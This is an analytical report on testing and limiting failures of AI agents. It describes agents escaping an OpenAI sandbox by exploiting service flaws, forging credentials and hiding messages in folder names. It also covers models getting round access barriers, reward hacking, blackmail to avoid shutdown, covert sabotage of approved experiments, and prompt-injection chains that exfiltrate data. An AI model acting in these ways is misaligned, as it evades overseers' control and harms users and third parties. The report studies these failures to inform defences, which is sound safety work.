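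The events at OpenAI gave the pessimists some new evidence, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and agents still got out of it. In May and June 2026, agents exploited several flaws in Artifactory, the service through which they installed software. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, but agents got back onto the internet the same day by another route. On 11 July they used two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and on 13 July they exploited another weakness in Artifactory to forge administrator credentials for it.

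The agents' results show that a new kind of searcher can quickly find flaws that earlier ones missed. In Böhme's terms, the agents had a finer net. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on last year's tools may therefore be far too low for this year's agents. But a handful of flaws in two companies' systems can't settle whether the supply is endless. Spring advises putting more effort into quick repairs and systems that can withstand an attack, which is reasonable even if he is wrong about the supply.

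### How much testing a low failure rate needs

A developer who can't count the missing kinds of failure can still try to put an upper limit on how often failures of any kind occur. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

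Five models had no incidents in AISI's challenge. By the rule of three, their 44 clean runs put an upper limit of 3/44, or about 7%, on their average incident rate. The limit for any one model is much higher. A model with nine of the 44 runs could misbehave 28% of the time and still have a 5% chance of a clean record. (This figure uses the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for so few runs.) Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, so AISI's data cannot show that each of the five was safer.

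Lower limits on the failure rate need far more testing. To show that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 runs without a failure. Even 141,006 runs without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 2 in 100,000, which allows up to about 21 failures a day for an agent that handles a million tasks a day.

Engineers of aircraft software usually aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out in 1993 that nobody can test for long enough to confirm such a rate. By the rule of three, confirming it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Building several versions of the software and taking a majority vote helps only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would also take an impractical amount of testing.

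In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed that, for someone with no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. A month without incidents is therefore reason to expect roughly another month without them, but not another ten years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

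Agents are easier than cars to test in large numbers, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and finish 30,000 short tasks in a day. Making those runs resemble real use is harder. A developer may also replace the model every few months, and the old model's failure-free record does not automatically apply to the new one.

### Forecasting a rare behaviour

Counting failures discards information, because a run that ended well may have come close to ending badly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close by using each question's probability of producing a harmful answer, which it calls the elicitation probability. This is a probability because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A question with an elicitation probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe in a single test, but researchers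 can often calculate that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or else estimate it by asking the question many times.

They then looked at how the *highest* probability grows as the number of questions increases. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. According to the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it should shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase:

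- 10,000 questions: exponent 4.5, or about 3 in 100,000
- 100,000 questions: exponent 3.4, or about 4 in 10,000

They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it. This method is based on the statistics of extremes, which testers of ordinary software also use. For example, *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates the largest difference in resource use that a fuzzer might find.

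The main experiments used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about fifty-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

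They also forecast whether instructions that give a model a role, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose options that increased its own power or kept it from being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues warn that these answers may not reflect what the models would do in more open situations.

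Other researchers have since found ways to measure rare behaviour with fewer tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model to make harmful answers more likely, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Without the alteration, 500 samples would most likely contain no harmful answers.

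Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They might find the worst tenth of a model's answers, then generate more questions like the ones that produced them and find the worst tenth again. Three such stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often 12 models would produce extremely long answers, which are costly rather than dangerous. The results varied substantially with the source of the questions, and Eshra and colleagues say that nobody should read them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They add that red teaming finds severe failures by searching for questions that provoke them, so it doesn't show how often such questions would otherwise come up.

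All three methods require someone to describe the behaviour in advance, because a computer has to recognise it in thousands of answers. They can show that a described failure will be more common than the tests suggested, but they cannot find failures that nobody has described. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the test questions, and did not study attackers who adapt. Applying their approach to an agent would be harder still. A run may last for days and change the systems it touches, so nobody can repeat it 500 times from the same starting point on the open internet.

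### What a limit covers

Tests can therefore put an upper bound on how often a defined and detectable failure occurs, for one version of a model and harness, on tasks from the same source as the tests. Such a bound can still be useful. Take the agent that repairs a hotel-software company's code in response to emails. Suppose the company replays 3,000 randomly chosen past emails in a sandbox, and a program checks every change for guests' personal details and finds none.

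By the rule of three, the agent leaks personal details in fewer than one change in 1,000. At sixty changes a day, that still allows about 22 leaks a year. To lower the limit to one a year, the company would need 65,700 clean runs. The limit covers only leaks that the checking program can recognise, and the company would have to repeat the runs after replacing the model or giving the agent a new tool.

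The company could also apply the Good–Turing estimate to the emails instead of the failures. If 60 of the 3,000 emails were the only ones of their type, about 2% of future emails will be of a type the agent has never been tested on, which is more than one a day if sixty arrive daily. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this idea to situations that have come up fewer times than a chosen minimum, because a single successful test is weak evidence that a system can handle a situation. Counting types of email requires no guesses about how the agent might fail, although someone still has to decide what makes two emails the same type.

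A low average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate on the unfamiliar emails. If the agent leaked personal details in one in twenty of them and handled all other emails perfectly, it would still stay within the overall limit of one in 1,000 (2% × 5% = 0.1%). That might be acceptable while such emails arrive by chance. But an attacker who discovered one that worked could send it every day, and the 3,000 clean runs would then no longer represent the emails the agent receives.

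## Can safeguards written for particular scenarios cover the failures?

Once engineers can describe a failure, they can forbid the behaviour, filter for signs of it, train the model on the situation, test for it again after every change, or script a recovery. Each of these safeguards can work very well against the failure it targets, but it is harder to say how much they help against failures that nobody has described.

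### What each safeguard does well

An explicit prohibition is the easiest safeguard to add, and agents often obey it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they prohibited internet use.

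OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists actions they must check with the user first, such as purchases. In workplace tests with deliberately ambiguous instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time without the policy and 7.4% with it. Data leaks fell less, from 14.1% to 8.8%.

However, a rule written for one scenario can miss a similar failure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old". A ban on deleting active files would not have saved the dental practice's backup, because nobody had opened it for months.

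A filter checks what goes into or comes out of an agent and blocks known patterns. The hotel-software company could use one to block any code change that contains something shaped like an email address or a card number. The filter would work as well on the ten-thousandth change as on the first, but it would let through a guest's name and room number.

A second model can look for patterns that are harder to define. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a system called auto-review checks commands that need extra permissions. OpenAI had not switched it on for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI later ran it on a sample of the records, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

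Training on described situations changes the model itself, so it can help even where there is no filter. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a program that invents planted commands and other attacks. With Astra, the share of planted commands that failed in OpenAI's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the success rate fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, an outside company, tried 1,810 attacks from its own collection. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gain seems smaller on attacks that OpenAI had not generated.

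A regression test recreates the conditions of a past failure to check whether it has come back. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built one from some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks by planting a second copy of the secret string in the surrounding software, where an agent could steal it without doing the task. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned task only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says it had not built training exercises to match this test.

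AISI also based its simulated challenges on real attacks by agents, yet Astra scored 0% on one test derived from recent incidents and 12% on another. A developer with only the first test might have concluded that Astra no longer attacked outsiders. Such tests also become outdated quickly. Microsoft's red team needed seven new categories of attack within fourteen months.

Finally, engineers can script a recovery. If a release reaches only half the hotels, for example, a program can restore the previous version everywhere. A scripted recovery is fast and predictable, and the company can rehearse it.

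### How much a partial list covers

Suppose an agent can fail in 1,000 ways, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second commonest failure mode then occurs half as often as the commonest, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. A developer writes perfect safeguards against the 100 commonest. To find the share of failures they stop, add up the frequencies of the guarded modes and divide by the total:

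Guarded: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19

All: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.49

Share stopped: 5.19 / 7.49 ≈ 69%

So safeguards against a tenth of the modes stop more than two-thirds of the failures. If there are a million modes instead, the total rises to 14.39, and the same 100 safeguards cover only 0.01% of the modes but still stop 36% of the failures.

Stopping more failures takes many more safeguards. Doubling the number of safeguards to 200 raises the share of failures stopped by about nine percentage points if there are 1,000 failure modes, and by about five if there are a million. To stop 90% of failures, the developer needs 473 safeguards in the first case and about 237,000 in the second.

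These figures count every failure equally, but rarer failures might do more damage, for example if developers have already dealt with the common disasters. If the damage per failure is proportional to rank, the hundredth mode occurs a hundredth as often as the first but does 100 times as much harm each time. Every mode then does the same total harm, so the safeguards prevent a share of the harm equal to the share of modes they cover. The table also shows a milder case, in which damage per failure grows with the square root of the rank, so the hundredth mode does ten times as much harm each time as the first.

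| Damage per failure | Harm prevented, 1,000 modes | Harm prevented, 1 million modes |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every mode | 69% | 36% |
| Grows with the square root of rank | 30% | 0.9% |
| Proportional to rank | 10% | 0.01% |

In the bottom row, the developer with a million modes has stopped 36% of the failures but almost none of the harm, so a fall in the number of incidents would be a poor guide to safety. If damage rose even faster than rank, guarding the rarest modes first would make sense, but tests are least likely to have revealed those modes.

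Nobody has established that agent failures follow this pattern, so the percentages are only illustrations. The calculation also assumes that a blocked failure doesn't come back in another form.

### When a blocked agent takes another route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that a blocked failure will often come back in a different form. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. The system tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts to research a new one. After further bans, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to advertise it.

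Each penalty removes the option that scored highest. The next highest is probably similar, because whatever made the first option score well is also true of its neighbours. The argument has three premises:

- The system searches for ways to reach a goal, so it keeps searching when one way is closed.
- The options are too numerous and complicated for anyone to list all those that resemble the blocked one. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can check every square.
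- Developers have not given the system an exact account of what they value. A chess program has one, because the rules define a win, so nobody has to ban bad moves one at a time.

The system in the example also becomes more capable after each ban, which gives it options that nobody had considered when writing the penalty.

The hotel-software agent shows when the argument holds. Suppose one of the automated tests is faulty and blocks an urgent fix. The agent can get the fix released in several ways or report the problem, and it picks the option with the highest score. These scores are invented:

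| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the faulty test so that it passes | 9 |
| Tell the release tool to skip the test | 8 |
| Copy the fix straight to the hotels' servers | 6 |
| Report that the release is blocked | 3 |

If the company forbids rewriting tests, the agent skips the test. If the company also forbids skipping tests, the agent copies the fix to the servers. If the company forbids that as well, the agent reports the problem, unless it has found another option that scores more than 3.

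The company can escape this sequence by changing the scores instead of deleting options. Training might make the agent give a low score to any way round a test, including ways the company has not thought of. Or the company could make the remaining routes hard enough, or reporting rewarding enough, that reporting scores highest. Limits on access and spending make many routes harder at once.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky that he largely agreed. But he took the argument as a reason not to build systems that maximise a stated goal with a list of exceptions, and he expected sensible developers to try something else. Today's models partly fit his expectation, because their developers train them on examples and feedback rather than writing out a goal with penalties attached.

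Training a model on a set of bans may allow it to learn the general rule behind them. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. A robot that treats these bans as examples could infer that it should not break vases at all. One commenter points out that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another objects that the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation of every reward it has received.

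OpenAI has tested how often its models try to get round a block. In one test, the agent has just met a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other test, auto-review has just rejected one of the agent's commands. Sol repeated the command or evaded the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra.

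So Yudkowsky's argument describes a tendency that varies between models and between barriers, and training can reduce it. Astra's behaviour with the ExploitGym decoy also supports this, because Astra nearly always failed at its task and still didn't take the easier route. However, OpenAI warns that two planted decoys provide limited evidence about other tasks.

Astra also used forbidden methods in a broader test. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. Astra was denied access through the normal method, so it used an administrative connection to write the users directly into the database. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login credentials, although it received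 fewer flags overall.

### The July repair at OpenAI

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took offline the service that agents used to install software, after they had brought it down. The company blocked the weakness that had given the agents administrator rights, withdrew a login they had shared, and restricted the requests the service would accept. Rebuilding the service also wiped the agents' message board. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed.

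The cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website by another route. Sixteen hours later, an agent started a new message board. Agents now left their messages in folder names instead of in files.

This looks much like the sequence Yudkowsky described. OpenAI had closed particular routes, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and looked for help elsewhere. But it is not a clean test of his argument, because OpenAI had not set out to stop the messages.

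The model's training probably contributed too. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board and internet connection existed, and that training had in rare cases rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The agents may therefore have been repeating a learned habit as much as working out a new plan. Either way, repairing the service could not remove the behaviour from the model.

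### Rewarding an agent for stopping

OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round an obstacle. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a simulated social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more access to the computer than it needed, used that access to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

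OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through. It is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the hotel-software example, reporting a blocked release would then score more than 3, which would make every forbidden route less attractive, including those that nobody has listed.

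The difficulty is telling impossible tasks from hard ones. In May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet from files on the internet, a task OpenAI had not meant to make impossible. The company's training runs are too large for it to check that every problem has a proper solution. A model might also learn to call hard tasks impossible, because that would earn the reward with less work. Astra solved a few of the hardest ExploitGym problems, and an agent that gives up early would miss such solutions.

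OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions when they come across exposed passwords or persuasive agents. All of these featured in the July attack. The company hopes to teach general habits, and says future incidents may look different.

### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that models from several companies would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then tried to train this behaviour out of its own models, beginning with about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In each, an AI system had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. These examples had surprisingly little effect, but ones that also explained the reasons for behaving well worked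 much better.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

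In the examples of advice, a human user has the ethical dilemma and the model only talks to them, whereas in the test the model has tools and must act. Training on these examples still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

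Training on near-copies of the test scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in audits that covered other situations, so it removed a warning sign but left most of the problem in place. Anthropic had used such examples to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations.

A model may also behave well in conversation but badly as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers have paid less attention to this gap than to unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame Claude 4's blackmail on its training against harmful behaviour, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. Simply adding descriptions of tools to these conversations, even tools that were no help with the request, substantially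 reduced misbehaviour.

There may be a deeper reason why safety carries over to new tasks less well than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) compares learning from a teacher who works safely with learning from one who ignores safety. A drone that can ignore safety flies straight to its target, and moving the target a metre changes the route only slightly. If there is a forbidden zone in between, moving the target a metre can switch the best route from the left side of the zone to the right, so practice on one target teaches the drone less about the next.

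Slutzky and colleagues made this precise for a simple mathematical system. They measured how sharply the best behaviour changes between tasks with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible value of this ratio:

change in the best behaviour / change in the task

If two tasks differ by 0.1, the behaviours they need can differ by up to 0.2 when the constant is 2 and by up to 5 when it is 50. Slutzky and colleagues required the safe system to cope with any disturbance, such as a gust of wind, up to a fixed limit. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, the constant for safe behaviour can be any number of times larger than the constant for unsafe behaviour. A higher constant generally makes it harder to learn from a limited number of tasks.

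The same pattern appeared in experiments with a simulated drone and with a language model that handled customer records. Each learned about equally well from either teacher on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble copying the safe teacher on new ones. The proof covers only a simple kind of system, and the language model, LLaMA-3.2, is old. The results show only that safe behaviour may take more varied training than the skill itself, not that it cannot carry over to new tasks.

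Other evidence is mixed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried training models on documents that describe well-behaved AI systems. Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about its principles and stories about admirable AI systems. It also found that documents about a model's intended values helped later training on simple conversations carry over to complex work as an agent. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of such documents faded as the tests became less like the training, and that on tests of agents, the model did no differently from one trained without them. The companies used different documents and tests, so the results may not conflict.

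Safety training does at least seem to survive later training for other purposes. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gain in safety remained after agents were trained to be more helpful, contrary to its prediction that most of the gain would be lost.

Even so, people who look for failures in new situations still find them. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an agent at an AI company disagrees with an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but all of them sometimes interfered openly. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for instance, interfered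 in five of its 20 runs.

In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors. It deleted the spreadsheet line that recorded a $35,000 payment to him, but refused to rewrite board minutes to make it look as if the board had approved the payment. It recognised the obvious forgery but not the less familiar steps that served the same fraud. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so their rates do not measure how often such failures happen in real use. Still, the results show that good performance on last year's scenario is only weak evidence about performance on this year's.

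### Recovery without a script

Robots that work far from people meet disturbances that nobody planned a response to. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, studied reports from 445 dives by Sentry, an underwater robot that explores the deep sea. In 192 of the dives (43%), something went differently from the plan. The causes included flooded sensors, software crashes, contact with the seabed and operator mistakes. Sentry had to abort only 24 of these dives and completed its main scientific work in the other 168, so about 95% of all dives succeeded.

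In some of those recoveries the robot's own software dealt with the problem, and in others the operators did, for example by ordering slower speeds after a badly placed sensor had made the robot drift off course. The recoveries are therefore not all evidence for scripts, or for robots that think for themselves. But the record shows that a system can fail often and still do its job.

Thierauf and Scheutz argue that robots should work out more of their own recoveries from faults. A scripted robot has a fixed response to each fault that its developers imagined. Thierauf and Scheutz instead want the robot to record a fault's cause, its effect and the conditions under which it occurs, then use its ordinary planning software to work around the fault. For example, a robot might learn that switching on one power channel overwhelms the rest of its electrical system. It could then avoid that channel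 in later tasks, or tell its operators that it cannot do a task that requires the channel. They have not yet built and tested this on the framework they propose.

The same ability is riskier in an agent on the internet. A robot that finds an unscripted way round a broken thruster is doing what its operators want, while OpenAI's agents found ways round a repaired service that were also unscripted. Because an agent can use this ability to escape as well as to recover from a fault, its developers need to decide which obstacles it may work around and which should make it stop.

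## Can harm be limited without a complete list?

General limits apply whatever the cause of a failure, but each one bounds one kind of damage and leaves others open.

Suppose three developers maintain a free software library that reads invoices, and companies build it into their accounting programs. The developers use an agent to fix bugs in the library.

### What each limit bounds

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The bug-fixing agent only has to change the repository that holds the library's code, so it gets no access to the developers' other projects. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to enforce such a rule. The agent runs in a compartment, and the kernel blocks every function that the compartment has no right to call, whatever text the model produces. Least privilege limits what the agent can damage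 directly, but the agent can still misuse the access it needs, for example by deleting the library's code.

A network allowlist lists the addresses an agent may contact and blocks the rest, which limits where the agent can send data. Reid and colleagues add that an agent should treat a web address supplied by an outsider as information rather than visit it. Even fetching a page sends data out, because the request contains the page's address and an agent can write a message into that address. OpenAI found agents communicating in much this way during training. An allowlist also doesn't control what a permitted server does with a request, which it could forward to the rest of the internet.

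Caps on spending and speed limit the damage that can build up before someone steps in. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on an agent's rate of actions, its total use of resources and how often it uses each tool, but note that the thresholds are hard to choose. If each agent has its own cap, the group's total still grows with the number of agents. With a limit of $200 a day each, 1,200 agents, about the number on the main message board at OpenAI in July, could spend $240,000 a day.

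Making actions reversible, as with the thirty-day store for deleted files, limits how long a loss lasts. If the repository keeps every old version, the developers can undo a bad change in minutes, but they cannot make a published password secret again.

Delays before irreversible actions give people time to object. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a deal between two companies' agents becomes final. A delay doesn't limit harm if nobody reviews the pending actions, and it holds up urgent security fixes as much as harmful changes.

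A narrower operating scope restricts which tasks an agent can take on, much as an operational design domain restricts where a car can drive itself. An agent that only turns insurance claims into structured data needs few tools, so it has few ways to cause harm, though it can still misread many claims.

### The largest loss

The developers let their agent spend $200 a day on rented test computers and write to the library's repository, but not send mail. They check the spending every Monday. Every night, a program that the agent cannot reach copies the repository. If a developer's day of work is worth $400, the largest direct loss is:

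- spending until the next check: 7 × $200 = $1,400
- a day's work by three developers, lost since the last copy: 3 × $400 = $1,200
- a day for one developer to restore the code: $400

The total is $3,000, whether the agent follows a planted command, misreads an instruction or fails in some way nobody has described. This holds if the rental company refuses charges above the cap and the developers notice missing code the same day. If the developers never checked the spending, the total could reach $73,000 in a year.

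It also leaves out everyone else. Suppose a bug report contains a planted command, and the agent obeys it:

1. The agent adds a few lines to the library that collect passwords from any computer running it.
2. The developers' release program automatically publishes the new version.
3. Accounting companies' computers download the update overnight.
4. The new lines run with all the access of the accounting programs, so they can read invoices and send mail.

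The agent has stayed within its spending cap, changed only its own repository and sent no mail. But if 2,000 companies each spend $3,000 on cleanup, the harm totals $6 million, or 2,000 times the largest direct loss.

Something similar happened in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. One of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's login credentials to a collection point Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had no information about the company when it published the package.

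The invoice library's developers therefore need a limit at step 2 as well. They could send each new version to 20 volunteer companies a week before releasing it to all users. If the volunteers notice the problem within that week, the harm to others is at most 20 × $3,000 = $60,000.

### Ruling out a kind of failure by design

Some designs aim to make a whole class of failure impossible instead of capping its cost. The best-known example for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 to stop planted commands. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie:

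1. A planning model reads the request, but none of the applicants' data, and writes a short program: fetch the records, summarise them, send the summary to Julie.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against rules about where that data may go.

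If an applicant's record contains a command to email everything to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot send email. The planning model has already finished the program, so the command cannot add a step. It can still make the summary wrong or affect which of the program's existing branches runs. CaMeL also does not protect against a bad request. For example, if the dentist asks for disk space to be freed, the planning model could write a program that deletes old_2025.

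The protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent put the summary of the applicants into a message for a second agent to send. The second agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's instructions, including a planted command that had survived in the summary, and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. In their larger test, with 949 attack cases for each of five models, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another in this way. A version that passes data between agents separately from instructions stopped all of them.

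On 112 workplace tasks, CaMeL's protection lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping data and instructions apart between agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

The price is much higher when an agent cannot plan its steps in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to react to what it finds, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. They tested CaMeL and three other ways of restricting what an agent can do, using four models:

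| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10–60% | 12–38% |
| DRIFT: makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 12–37% | 1–6% |
| Progent: updates access rights during the task | 3–25% | 0–2% |
| Tool Filter: chooses the tools at the start | 2–8% | 0–4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score here means little, because the agent did none of its work. The four models tested are old, and a newer one might write programs that allow for more possibilities, but no model can plan for a page whose contents it cannot guess. CaMeL had done well on an earlier test, AgentDojo, which did not expose this weakness because only six of its 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan.

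Other defences disrupt ordinary tasks less. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a defence with seven custom rules stopped every attack in its tests. On a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the defence had a review rate of 0.89% and a block rate of 0.11%. But somebody had to write those rules for that particular environment, so they are closer to safeguards for a specific scenario than to a design that rules out the failure.

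CaMeL's rules about where data may go raise the same difficulty. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) objects to having people write new security policies for each task. It instead compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if planted commands cannot make it reveal anything the copy would not. This test doesn't require a list of forbidden disclosures, but an agent whose plan already leaks private data would pass it.

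*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) predicts that a model designed never to follow instructions found in data would resist many planted commands but probably not all, because a model that uses data must let the data affect its output. For example, a false statement that the old backup has moved contains no instruction, but it could lead an agent to delete the backup.

### Guaranteed safe AI

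A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's effects on the world will stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this "guaranteed safe AI" and give it three parts. For the dental practice's agent, they might be:

- a safety specification, which says in mathematical terms what is acceptable: the agent never erases the last copy of a patient's record
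- a world model, which describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings: which copies exist, and what each command does to them
- a verifier, which provides a proof that anyone can check: no sequence of commands open to the agent breaks the specification, provided that the world model is right

The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. A world model is necessary because the command alone doesn't reveal whether its effect on the world will be harmful. For example, a delete command is harmless if another copy exists but disastrous if it removes the only one.

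Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this level of confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its restrictions within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to build such a model. Even with the rules, it would be hard to give software accurate enough data about the real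 situation.

Both objections apply to the dental practice. Suppose the world model includes a second copy of every record because the backup program reports success each night, but the program has been writing empty files since March. The agent deletes the only good copy, and the records are lost even though the proof contains no error. The specification may also be wrong, for example if it covers patients' records but omits the X-rays. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a sound check of an incorrect specification gives false assurance.

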